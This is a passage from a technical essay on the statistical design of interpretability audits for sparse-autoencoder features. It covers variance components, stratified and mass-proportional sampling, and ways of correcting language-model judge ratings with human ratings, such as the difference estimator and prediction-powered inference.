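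$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between neurons. This is zero when $n = N$, whatever the neurons are like. With $s = .098$ and $N = 80$, the formula gives .029, .014 and .006, so it reproduces all three figures. Draws with replacement, the usual meaning of the "bootstrapping" that the paper describes, do not fit, because $s$ would have to be .092 for 10 neurons and .044 for 60.

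The fast convergence is therefore partly an artefact. As an estimate of the average across all of DINOv2's neurons, the 80-neuron average has a standard error of .098/√80, or .011. With 60 neurons, the standard error is .013, more than twice the spread in the table.

The figures for images and trials have a different problem. These designs apparently keep all 80 neurons, so their figures leave out the error from sampling neurons. Thirty thoroughly tested neurons did give a steadier average than 80 neurons with three trials each, but this is also weak evidence for testing fewer neurons more thoroughly, because the paper does not report how many judgments each design used.

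I would therefore not rest the case for breadth on this pilot. Colin and colleagues also give a better reason, which is that more judgments make the scores of the chosen neurons more precise, but the sample becomes more representative only if it includes more neurons. This follows from the variance formula, without simulation. Their main study used sparse autoencoders and was suitably broad. In the task where people pointed to the part of an image that activates a feature, it had 1,677 trials per model, spread over 545 to 1,305 features.

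Label collection for other purposes shows a similar pattern. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict how a whole panel labelled the emotion in dialogues from a few of the panel's labels. Spreading a fixed number of labels across many items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them statistically significant. In one of the three dialogue collections, the first extra label on an item reduced the prediction loss by .583 and the second by .221.

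### What D-studies changed in benchmarks

Nobody seems to have published a D-study of feature ratings, but Messing ran several for language-model benchmarks and annotation tasks. In the applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors, which leave out variation from the choice of judge and prompt, were 53 to 70% too small.

The safety application used 141 responses from four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give hazardous answers. Three language models judged each response. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions had almost no effect on its own, though it affected some judges more than others.

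Messing then projected the standard error and cost of 360 designs. The baseline was one judge and one prompt for all 141 responses. Using fewer responses and more judges reduced the standard error by only 9% at the same cost, because with so few responses, dropping any of them raises the error noticeably. Three judges and three prompts reduced the error by 49% but cost nine times as much. Running every combination of five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the baseline and reduced the error by only another 5%.

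The gains were larger on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that needs no judge because it has an answer key. Messing compared three ways to allocate the same number of model calls. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the allocation based on a D-study. Asking each question once gave smaller errors than asking three times, but the error stopped falling when the questions ran out. The D-study's allocation also used all the questions first, but then added new wordings of the prompt, and at larger budgets its error was about half that of asking each question once.

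That halving does not carry over to feature audits, because it came from having only 200 questions, 30 of which had been used in a pilot. An audit of a dictionary with 20,000 live features will not run out of features. The finding about repetitions should transfer better, since adding features reduces trial noise anyway.

More data can also make a naive interval less trustworthy. Messing computed 95% intervals from one judge with one prompt, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts in the study, because the intervals had narrowed around a single judge's opinion.

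*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters and items a study needs to detect a difference between two systems. When the analysis accounted for each rater's consistent behavior across items, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

### Adaptive allocation for single features

All these designs fix the number of judgments per item in advance. An adaptive method adjusts that number as the scores come in, which can save a lot of money when the scores of individual items matter.

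*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides scoring trials among a fixed list of chatbot answers to keep the largest error on any answer as small as possible. A language model scores some answers the same way every time and others erratically, so the method gives the next trial to the answer with the largest $\sigma^2_i/n_i$, where $\sigma^2_i$ is the trial variance for answer $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of trials so far. The variances are unknown at first, so the method divides some trials evenly among the answers to estimate them, then uses cautious upper estimates.

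In a test on 1,000 answers, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge of helpfulness, the adaptive method's largest error was .27 after 50,000 trials. Splitting the trials evenly gave a largest error of .41 with 50,000 trials and .29 with 100,000, so the adaptive method needed roughly half as many trials to reach a similar error.

An audit that reports an average would gain little from this. Even for a fixed list of features, the error of the average is smallest when trials are proportional to $\sigma_i$, while Saha and colleagues' method makes them proportional to $\sigma^2_i$. A feature whose scores have three times the usual standard deviation would get nine times as many trials instead of three. A dictionary also usually has more features to sample, so further trials are a poor use of the budget. In the illustration with 1,200 features and a fixed rater, unlimited trials would lower the standard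 error only from .0096 to .0087.

The method suits an audit that reports scores for individual features and needs each score to be reliable, but it addresses only trial noise. Saha and colleagues define the true score as the judge's own long-run average, so a feature that the judge misinterprets will get a precise but wrong score.

### How good the pilot has to be

Every calculation so far assumes that the auditors know the components, and pilots estimate them badly. Fortunately, the best division is not very sensitive to them. If the estimate of the ratio $A/B$ is wrong by a factor $q$, the two main terms of the crossed design's variance add up to

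$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}\right)$$

times their minimum. For $q = 2$ this is 1.06. In the illustration, an estimate of the rater variance that is half or double the true value raises the standard error from .0268 to .0275, or by about 3%. If $A$ is also wrong by a factor of two in the opposite direction, so that $q = 4$, the increase is 11%. The nested design with set-up and recruiting costs is even more forgiving, and loses about 1% if the rater variance is wrong by a factor of two.

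If the pilot estimates that strictness does not vary between raters, the formula would give one rater and 1,200 features, and the auditors would report a standard error that ignores strictness. They should never use a single rater because a small pilot gave an estimate of zero.

Adding raters improves the pilot more than adding ratings. If eight raters judge the same 40 features once each, the pilot needs only 320 ratings, but it estimates the rater variance with a standard error of .0016, compared with .0024 for the earlier pilot with three raters and 1,200 ratings. The chance of a zero estimate falls from about 14% to about 6%. Because this pilot uses only one set of passages per feature and one trial, it can't separate all six components, but it estimates $A$, $B$ and $C$, which are all we need to divide the budget between features and raters.

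The pilot has to cross raters with features, because otherwise it can estimate only $B$ out of the three, but not every rater has to rate every feature. In *Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs*, Jorgensen, Van der Ark and Ten Hove simulated studies with 384 ratings in which small teams of raters each assessed a few people. Estimates of reliability showed almost no bias even when 83 to 99% of the possible combinations were missing. Teams of two or four gave slightly more precise estimates than teams of eight, mainly because the same budget then covered more people. Whether the teams overlapped made no difference. An audit can therefore divide the pilot's features among pairs of raters, provided the pilot still includes enough raters.

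For annotation with a single judge, Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 items, three prompt wordings and five repetitions, or about 450 calls. In simulations under the default assumptions, the D-study always identified the most useful change to the design. Identifying that change is easier than estimating the variance components accurately, and it is enough to decide what to spend the budget on next.

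The final standard error should, if possible, not depend on the pilot. If each of the six raters in the nested design receives a random set of 200 features, their six averages are independent estimates of the same quantity, and the standard deviation of those averages divided by √6 is a valid standard error. It includes the variation from rater strictness, feature sampling and all the noise, so the auditors don't need to estimate each component. With only six averages, a 95% interval has to extend 2.6 standard errors on either side instead of the usual two. In the illustration, that is about 5 points on either side. It would be 3.5 with twelve raters and 100 features each.

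The pilot's contents can matter more than its size. In Messing's MMLU study, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean across four versions. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the model wrote longer answers, many of which were cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share to 70%, and a D-study would then have seemed to justify adding more wordings to average out a faulty prompt. Messing dropped the prompt instead. Auditors who find a very large rater variance should likewise read some of the ratings before recruiting more raters, in case one rater has misunderstood the task.

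## Sampling features by group and with unequal probability

The designs so far draw features at random from the whole dictionary. Stratified sampling first divides the dictionary into groups, called strata, using what auditors know about each feature before anyone rates it, such as how often it fires and which layer it comes from. It then draws a separate random sample from each group.

### Why stratifying removes the variance between groups

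Stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ features, so its weight is $W_h = N_h/N$. The scores in it have a true average of $\bar Y_h$ and a standard deviation of $S_h$. The auditors rate $n_h$ random features from each stratum, find their average score $\bar y_h$, and report $\sum_h W_h \bar y_h$.

Each score's distance from the overall average $\bar Y$ is its distance from the stratum average plus the stratum's distance from $\bar Y$. Squaring and averaging gives

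$$\sigma^2 = \sum_h W_h S_h^2 + \sum_h W_h (\bar Y_h - \bar Y)^2$$

with no cross term, because distances from a stratum's own average sum to zero. A simple random sample of $n$ features has variance $\sigma^2/n$, which includes both parts. The stratified estimate is a weighted sum of independent averages, so its variance is

$$V = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}\left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)$$

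The bracket is the finite-population correction, which matters only if the auditors rate a sizeable part of a stratum. The averages $\bar Y_h$ do not appear in the formula, so differences between strata do not add to the variance. Under proportional allocation, where $n_h = nW_h$, the formula without the correction becomes $\sum_h W_h S_h^2/n$, which is the variance of a simple random sample minus the part between strata. Stratifying removes that part because it fixes the number of features drawn from each stratum, so the sample can't contain too many from an easy one by chance.

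How much stratifying helps depends on the population. In *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran (1977) estimates the total population of 64 American cities, 19.6 million, from a sample of 24. The standard error is 2.4 million with simple random sampling and 1.4 million with proportional allocation to two strata, the 16 largest cities and the other 48. In the illustration with 20,000 features, the variance of the yes-or-no scores is .174, and differences between the dense, medium and rare groups account for only .004 of it. With 200 ratings, stratifying reduces the standard error of the feature share only from .0295 to .0292, because the dense group, though very different from the others, contains just 1% of the features.

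### Neyman's allocation

Proportional allocation is seldom the most precise. Neyman (1934) showed that, for a fixed total number of ratings, the variance is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h S_h$. A stratum deserves more ratings if it is large or if its members differ a lot. Cochran's version allows the cost of a rating, $c_h$, to vary between strata. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\left(\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}\right)\left(\sum_h c_h n_h\right) \ge \left(\sum_h W_h S_h \sqrt{c_h}\right)^2$$

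The right-hand side does not depend on the allocation, and the two sides are equal when

$$n_h \propto \frac{W_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

The finite-population correction subtracts $\sum_h W_h^2 S_h^2/N_h$ from the variance. This amount is the same for every allocation, so the correction does not change which allocation is best, unless the formula assigns a stratum more features than it has. In Cochran's example, the large cities vary about three times as much as the others, and the formula assigns almost exactly 12 cities to each stratum. That allocation reduces the standard error to 1.0 million.

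For yes-or-no scores, $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is the interpretable share of the stratum. $S_h$ lies between .3 and .5 whenever $p_h$ is between 10% and 90%, so the allocation depends mostly on the weights, and auditors can guess $S_h$ with little loss of precision. If all ten pilot features from a stratum are interpretable, the estimate of $S_h$ is zero and the formula would assign that stratum no ratings, so auditors should not rely on that estimate. Each stratum needs at least two ratings for auditors to estimate its variance.

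Neyman argued against purposive selection, in which statisticians chose districts whose averages on known characteristics matched the whole country's. Gini and Galvani had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts this way and found the results unsatisfactory. Neyman pointed out that the method relied on assumptions about how the known characteristics related to the one being estimated, while a random sample from every stratum did not. He wrote that without random selection there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors".

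Hand-picked sets of features have the same limitation. *ContextBench* (2025) tests methods for changing a text so that it activates a chosen feature. It uses 205 hand-curated features covering 27 combinations of firing frequency, diversity and locality, and excludes features that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. This variety is useful in a benchmark, but an average over those features would not estimate any property of a dictionary, even though the 27 groups look like strata.

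### One sample for two estimands

For the feature share, the weights in the illustration are .01 for dense features, .19 for medium and .80 for rare. With 200 ratings at equal cost, Neyman's formula gives a sample of about 2 dense, 42 medium and 156 rare features, and the standard error is .029.

For the mass share, each group's share of mass, $M_h$, replaces $W_h$. This works because every feature within a group has the same mass. The weights become .40, .45 and .15, and the formula gives sample sizes of about 81, 92 and 27. The standard error is .032 before the finite-population correction and .029 after it. The correction matters because the sample includes 81 of the 200 dense features.

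The table shows how each allocation does on both estimands, with the correction included.

| Allocation | Dense / medium / rare | Error, feature share | Error, mass share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to number of features | 2 / 38 / 160 | .029 | .133 |
| Neyman, for the feature share | 2 / 42 / 156 | .029 | .133 |
| Neyman, for the mass share | 81 / 92 / 27 | .062 | .029 |
| Equal thirds | 67 / 67 / 66 | .041 | .032 |
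| Compromise | 50 / 61 / 89 | .036 | .035 |

No sample is best for both. Two dense features can't represent 40% of the mass, and 27 rare features are too few to represent 80% of the dictionary. The compromise minimizes the sum of the two variances. That sum has the same form as before, with $W_h^2 + M_h^2$ in place of $W_h^2$, so

$$n_h \propto S_h\sqrt{W_h^2 + M_h^2}$$

Each standard error is then a little over a fifth larger than its minimum. Auditors who care more about one estimand can multiply its squared weight by a constant.

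Neyman recommended proportional allocation when the survey's uses are unknown at the time of sampling, because a wrongly adjusted allocation can do worse. This is good advice for averages that count every unit equally, but in this illustration proportional allocation makes the error of the mass share more than four times as large as necessary. Auditors who might later report a mass share should include plenty of dense features from the start.

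The allocation need not be exactly optimal. *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* repeats Cochran's observation that the error changes little near the optimum. Dividing the sample equally among the three groups, which requires no calculation, raises the error of the mass share by only 10%.

Differences in rating effort can change the allocation more. Suppose a rare feature takes four times as much effort to rate as any other, because finding enough passages on which it fires requires searching a lot of text. To estimate the mass share with the effort of 200 ordinary ratings, an auditor should then rate about 72 dense, 81 medium and 12 rare features.

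### Sampling in proportion to mass

Real features within a group do not all have the same mass. Auditors can deal with this by giving each feature its own probability of selection. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ enters the sample. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed dividing each observation by this probability. For the feature share, the estimate is

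$$\hat\theta_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

A feature with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, on behalf of the similar features that the draw missed. The estimate is unbiased, because feature $i$ contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, which averages out to $y_i$. The Hájek estimator uses the same weights but divides by their sum instead of $N$:

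$$\hat\theta_{H} = \frac{\sum y_i/\pi_i}{\sum 1/\pi_i}$$

For the mass share, the natural choice is a probability proportional to mass, $\pi_i = n a_i/\sum_j a_j$. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the interpretable mass, divided by the total mass, is then

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j a_j}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{a_i y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} y_i$$

The masses cancel, and the estimate is just the share of sampled features that are interpretable. (A feature with more than $1/n$ of the mass would need a probability above 1, so it has to be in every sample.)

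An invented dictionary of five features shows how the estimators behave. Features A to E have 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the mass, and all except A are interpretable, so the true mass share is 60% and the true feature share is 80%. For a sample of two, the features' probabilities of being included are .8, .6, .3, .2 and .1. To draw the sample, we lay the features end to end along a line, each as long as its probability. We then pick a random point in the first unit of the line and take the feature at that point and the one a unit further along, which allows only five possible samples.

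| Sample | Chance | Mass share | Feature share, Horvitz-Thompson | Feature share, Hájek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 40% | 50% | 33% | 57% |
| A, C | 30% | 50% | 67% | 73% |
| A, D | 10% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| B, D | 10% | 100% | 133% | 100% |
| B, E | 10% | 100% | 233% | 100% |
| Average | | 60% | 80% | 73% |

For the sample of B and E, for instance, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is (1/.6 + 1/.1)/5, or 233%, which is impossible for a share. Horvitz-Thompson is right on average, but its root mean square error is 60 points. The Hájek estimate has a root mean square error of only 17 points, although it is 7 points too low on average.

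According to *Worth Weighting?* (2017), the bias of the Hájek estimator is proportional to one over the expected sample size, at least when units are selected independently. The standard error falls more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so with 200 features the bias hardly matters.

The Hájek estimator can be less precise than the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, repeat the conventional wisdom that Hájek is preferable when scores and selection probabilities are negatively correlated, and they show that a strong enough positive correlation favours Horvitz-Thompson. If the probabilities are exactly proportional to the scores and the sample size is fixed, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate equals the true value in every sample. They also propose using the data to choose a blend of the two estimators,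 whose variance in large samples is never higher than that of either one. For a feature share estimated from a mass-proportional sample, Hájek is the sensible default if heavy features tend to be less interpretable, as they are in the illustration.

There, 200 independent draws in proportion to mass would include about 80 dense, 90 medium and 30 rare features, close to Neyman's allocation for the mass share. The standard error of the mass share is .035, compared with .032 for the stratified sample before the correction, because the number of features drawn from each group varies by chance. The same draws estimate the feature share with a standard error of .120 under Horvitz-Thompson and .059 under Hájek. Auditors can combine the advantages of both sampling methods by forming strata and drawing in proportion to mass within each one.

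### What to stratify on

A good stratifier is known for every feature in the dictionary and predicts the scores. If a share $R^2$ of the variance in scores lies between the strata, $n$ ratings under proportional allocation are as precise as $n/(1 - R^2)$ ratings from a simple random sample. When the stratifier is a number roughly linearly related to the scores, $R^2$ is at most about the square of their correlation.

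Auditors can get firing frequency from the activations they already have to compute, and it separates features with large weights from those with small ones. How well it predicts interpretability varies. Zhang and Wang ranked the features in each dictionary by dominance and sampled separately from each quarter. With BatchTopK autoencoders, the language model judge ranked the passages correctly 61.5% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. With Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, the most dominant quarter did slightly better than the rest. Even for BatchTopK, the variance between quarters is only 0.0009, so the main reason to stratify by frequency is to control the weights.

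Auditors should put very dense features in their own stratum, but should not assume that these features are uninterpretable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, or even more than 50%. It finds that they reflect meaningful computations and sorts them into types, including some that track a token's position.

An audit that covers several layers can conveniently use them as strata and report a figure for each, but this probably improves precision only slightly. If the share of interpretable features had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across equally large layers, around an average of 80%, differences between layers would account for only 6% of the variance of a yes-or-no score. Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the earliest layers but no trend after the first few, so two strata, one for the first few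 layers and one for the rest, may capture most of the difference.

Decoder norm, the length of a feature's direction $d_i$, is often useless as a sampling weight. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, then rescaled every direction to length 1 and adjusted the encoder to compensate, so all features have the same norm. If a dictionary has unequal norms, auditors should weight each feature by its mass multiplied by its norm. The norm alone adds little that is easy to interpret.

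The most promising variable to stratify on is a cheap automatic score of each feature's explanation. Paulo and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 81 explanations and found rank correlations of .69 for fuzzing, .59 for detection and .32 for a method that only compares text embeddings. By their estimates, scoring all 20,000 features would cost about $135 for fuzzing with Llama 70B and about $10 for the embedding method. Taken at face value, a correlation of .69 means that stratifying on the fuzzing score would remove 48% of the variance, so 200 human ratings would give about as precise an estimate as 380 from a simple random sample.

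That is probably optimistic, because the human raters judged the same written explanations that the automatic methods used, and Paulo and colleagues averaged the ratings over at least five passages per feature. In *C²R*, three people did both the explaining and the judging for a total of 30 features sampled from two types of autoencoder, and their scores correlated with GPT-5 mini's at .74. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The automatic score also has to be fine enough to sort features. The detection scores discussed earlier, from 20 passages, left many features tied. Paulo and Belrose used 200 passages per feature, and a quarter of their scores were below .62 and a quarter above .80, which is enough spread to form several strata.

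### Strata instead of filters

Auditors may be tempted to rate only the features that a good predictor marks as promising. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two such predictors on an open-source model of protein structure. They sampled 50 features from each of three bands of firing frequency. They avoided high frequencies, where an earlier attempt had found almost nothing clearly interpretable. Of the 141 features that passed a screening step, 17 passed an intruder test judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

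One predictor was stability, or how closely a feature matched features in two other training runs. Nine of the 17 most stable features passed, compared with eight of the other 124. The other was residue precision, the share of a feature's activations that fall on its most common amino acid. Fourteen of the 25 features with high precision passed, compared with three of the other 116.

Filtering features by stability saves money but discards eight of the 17 that passed, including most of those that respond to functional sites in proteins. An audit that rated only the stable features would report that 53% are interpretable, compared with 12% for the full panel. Stratifying by stability avoids this bias because every feature can still be selected. By the formula above, it would remove 22% of the variance, and stratifying by residue precision would remove 39%.

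These gains apply to the judge's scores, which may not be the same as interpretability. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found the intruder slightly more often than the judge did. Residue precision may therefore predict the judge's scoring habits and be less useful with human raters. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of residue precision only after seeing the results on this panel, so its advantage could shrink on new features.

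A stratifier that has nothing to do with interpretability does no harm under proportional allocation. All the $\bar Y_h$ are equal, the part between groups is zero, and the stratified sample is about as precise as a simple random one. With any other allocation it costs precision. Suppose someone divides the 20,000 features into groups of 200, 3,800 and 16,000 at random, then rates 81, 92 and 27 of them to estimate the feature share. The standard error is

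$$\sqrt{.174\left(\frac{.01^2}{81} + \frac{.19^2}{92} + \frac{.80^2}{27}\right)} = .065$$

which is what a simple random sample of about 41 features would give. The other 159 ratings are wasted. Auditors who doubt their stratifier should therefore keep the allocation close to proportional to whichever weights define the estimand.

### Noisy ratings and shared raters

The calculations with yes-or-no scores assumed that every verdict was correct. With real ratings, $S_h^2$ has to include noise from raters, stimuli and trials as well as differences between features. A pilot estimate of $S_h$ includes most of this noise if each feature gets a single rating on its own passages, as in the main audit. The estimate would be too small if the pilot averaged several ratings per feature.

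Noise makes the variances of strata more alike. If the features' true scores have a variance of .060 in one stratum and .020 in another, the first should get 1.7 times as many ratings as the second, relative to its weight. Adding a noise variance of .070 to both, as in the illustration of variance components, reduces this ratio to 1.2.

Stratification can't remove the noise, either. In that illustration, differences between features contribute .040 to the variance of one rater's scores, and noise contributes .070. A stratifier that accounts for half of the .040 lowers the total from .110 to .090, a reduction of 18% instead of the 50% it would be without noise. The finite-population correction also applies only to the .040, so rating 81 of the 200 dense features reduces that stratum's variance by 15% instead of 40%, and even rating all 200 would leave the noise.

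A rater who scores every stratum causes a different problem. Cochran notes that the variance of a stratified estimate contains a covariance for each pair of strata, and that these vanish only if the samples are independent. The draws of features are independent, but a strict rater lowers all the stratum averages together, so each covariance equals the rater variance $\sigma^2_r$. The total contribution is

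$$\sum_h W_h^2 \sigma^2_r + 2\sum_{h<j} W_h W_j \sigma^2_r = \sigma^2_r\left(\sum_h W_h\right)^2 = \sigma^2_r$$

because the weights add up to 1. However the auditors divide the dictionary, the rater variance remains whole. With 200 features and one random rater, the stratifier just described reduces the standard error only from .0505 to .0495. Six raters with separate random subsets would bring it down to .030 without any strata, and to .028 with them.

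Giving each stratum its own rater would also remove the covariance, but a low average for the dense features might then only mean that they had the strictest rater. With the mass weights and three raters, the contribution would be $.385\,\sigma^2_r$. It is better to give each of the three raters a random third of every stratum, which reduces the contribution to $\sigma^2_r/3$ and keeps differences in overall strictness from distorting comparisons between strata.

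## Combining cheap model ratings with a few human ones

Stratifying on an automatic score uses the score only to decide which features people rate, but the score can also enter the estimate. If a language model rates every live feature, the estimate has no feature-sampling error, but it may be biased because the model may pass more or fewer features than people would. This bias doesn't shrink as the model rates more features.

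Suppose human judgment is the standard, and people would call a share $\theta$ of the features interpretable. The model's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of those features that it also passes. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of the other features that it fails. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show, the model then passes a share

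$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

of all features. The first term counts correct passes and the second counts false ones. If 70% of the features are interpretable and both rates are .9, the model passes .63 + .03, or 66%. With 20,000 ratings, the usual 95% interval would run from 65.3% to 66.7% and miss the true value by more than three points.

Using the same model to rate two dictionaries doesn't cancel the bias, because the bias depends on $\theta$. With the same error rates, the model would pass 34% of the features in a dictionary where 30% are interpretable. The true difference between the two dictionaries is 40 points, but the model's figures differ by only 32.

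### Correcting for the model's error rates

Auditors who know the error rates can solve the formula for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to language models. In the example, the correction gives (.66 + .9 − 1)/.8 = .70, which is the correct value.

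Auditors have to estimate the model's error rates from a calibration set, and small errors in those estimates can change the corrected result a lot. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for an estimated sensitivity of .871 and specificity of .968. Suppose it then called 5% of a large set similar (an invented figure). Correcting for these error rates would reduce that share to 2.1%. If the true specificity were .95, one standard error lower, the corrected share would be zero.

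The correction also magnifies errors when the model is a poor judge. If both rates are .6, the denominator is .2, and a 2-point error in $p$ becomes a 10-point error in the result. When the model flags nothing, the correction has no flags to adjust. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a batch in a study of AI agents that handle transactions, and concludes that a flag rate near zero reveals almost nothing about how common the problem is.

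The correction can in principle reuse the same calibration set for several dictionaries. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this requires the judge's error rates to stay the same across dictionaries. I would not count on that for features, because GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o much less often on borderline passages than on clear ones. The judge would probably have different error rates on a dictionary with more borderline features.

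### The difference estimator

Another method needs no error rates. Let $y_i$ be the human verdict on feature $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the model's verdict, each 1 for interpretable and 0 otherwise. For a dictionary of $N$ features,

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat y_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \hat y_i)$$

because the model's verdicts cancel. The auditors know the first average exactly, since the model has rated everything. They can estimate the second, the average gap between human and model verdicts, from a random subset of $n$ features that people also rate:

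$$\hat\theta_{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{subset}} (y_i - \hat y_i)$$

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. The average gap in a random subset equals, in expectation, the average gap across the whole dictionary, so inaccurate model ratings make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

The variance of the combined estimate is the variance of the gap between human and model ratings divided by $n$, the number of features people rate, apart from a small finite-population correction. Suppose people would call 70% of the features interpretable and the model agrees with them on 90%, with equally many errors in each direction. The gap is 0 for 90% of the features, 1 for 5% and −1 for 5%, so its variance is .10. The variance of the human ratings alone is .7 × .3, or .21. With 200 human ratings, adding the model's ratings lowers the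 standard error from .032 to .022. Matching that precision without the model would take 420 human ratings.

A constant bias in the model's ratings doesn't make the corrected estimate less precise. If all the model's errors were false passes, its uncorrected pass rate would be 80% instead of 70%, but the variance of the gap between model and human ratings would be .10 − .10², or .09, and the corrected estimate would be slightly more precise.

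A model that agrees with people on 90% of features does not always improve the estimate, though. If people would call 90% of the features interpretable, a model that passed every feature would reach that level of agreement. Human verdicts would also have a variance of only .09, so using a model with 90% agreement and balanced errors would give a worse estimate than ignoring it.

### Prediction-powered inference

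Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this idea from averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. They state that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator. Its 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta_D \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{gap}}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of the model's ratings. The second term allows for the model having rated only a sample of $N$ items, and it drops out when the model rates the whole dictionary.

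The basic method assumes that the model's ratings do not depend on the human ratings used to correct them. Auditors can easily violate this assumption, for example by revising the model's prompt until it agrees with people on 200 features. The gap between model and human ratings will then be smaller on those features than on others. Auditors should revise the prompt on one set of features and estimate the gap on another.

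A later version adds a tuning constant $\lambda$, which controls how much weight the model gets:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{subset}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{subset}}\right)$$

This is the difference estimator when $\lambda = 1$ and the human average when $\lambda = 0$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and that a suitable $\lambda$ makes its variance no larger than with human ratings alone. When the model has rated everything, the best $\lambda$ is the covariance of human and model ratings divided by the variance of the model's ratings. The estimate's variance is then $\sigma^2_y(1 - \rho^2)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and model ratings.

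For yes-or-no verdicts, auditors can compute the tuned estimate easily. They find the share of features that people pass, first among those the model passed and then among those it failed. They then weight each share by the fraction of the whole dictionary in that group. In the example, people pass 92.9% of the first group and 16.7% of the second. The model passed 70% of the dictionary and failed 30%, so the estimate is .70 × .929 + .30 × .167, or .70.

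| Method, with 200 human ratings | Variance times $n$ | Equivalent human ratings alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human average | .210 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | .152 | 277 |
| Difference estimator | .100 | 420 |
| Tuned difference estimator | .088 | 477 |

These figures follow from the large-sample variances that Chen and colleagues derive. They prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and their simulations show the same result. Auditors who can get human ratings for every dictionary they cover have little reason to use Rogan-Gladen.

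Tuning also turns the loss into a small gain when 90% of features are interpretable. The best $\lambda$ is then .44, which makes 200 human ratings as informative as 249 would be without the model ratings.

### Stratified and active forms

Auditors who use a single $\lambda$ assume that the model is equally trustworthy everywhere. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) for the stratified form, in which auditors estimate the gap separately in each stratum and combine the results with the usual stratum weights. They can also choose a separate $\lambda$ for each stratum. Neyman's allocation still applies, but with the standard deviation that remains after the model's ratings have explained part of the differences.

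Suppose that, in the illustration with 20,000 features, the model disagrees with people on 30% of the dense features, 10% of the medium ones and 5% of the rare ones, again with balanced errors. The best values of $\lambda$ are then .29, .76 and .84, respectively. With 200 human ratings, about half on dense features, combining them with the model's ratings gives a standard error of .021 for the mass share, compared with .029 for human ratings alone.

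The active form, which Zrnic and Candès developed, gives each feature its own probability $\pi_i$ of receiving a human rating and divides its gap by that probability, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

$$\hat\theta_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{subset}}\frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{\pi_i}$$

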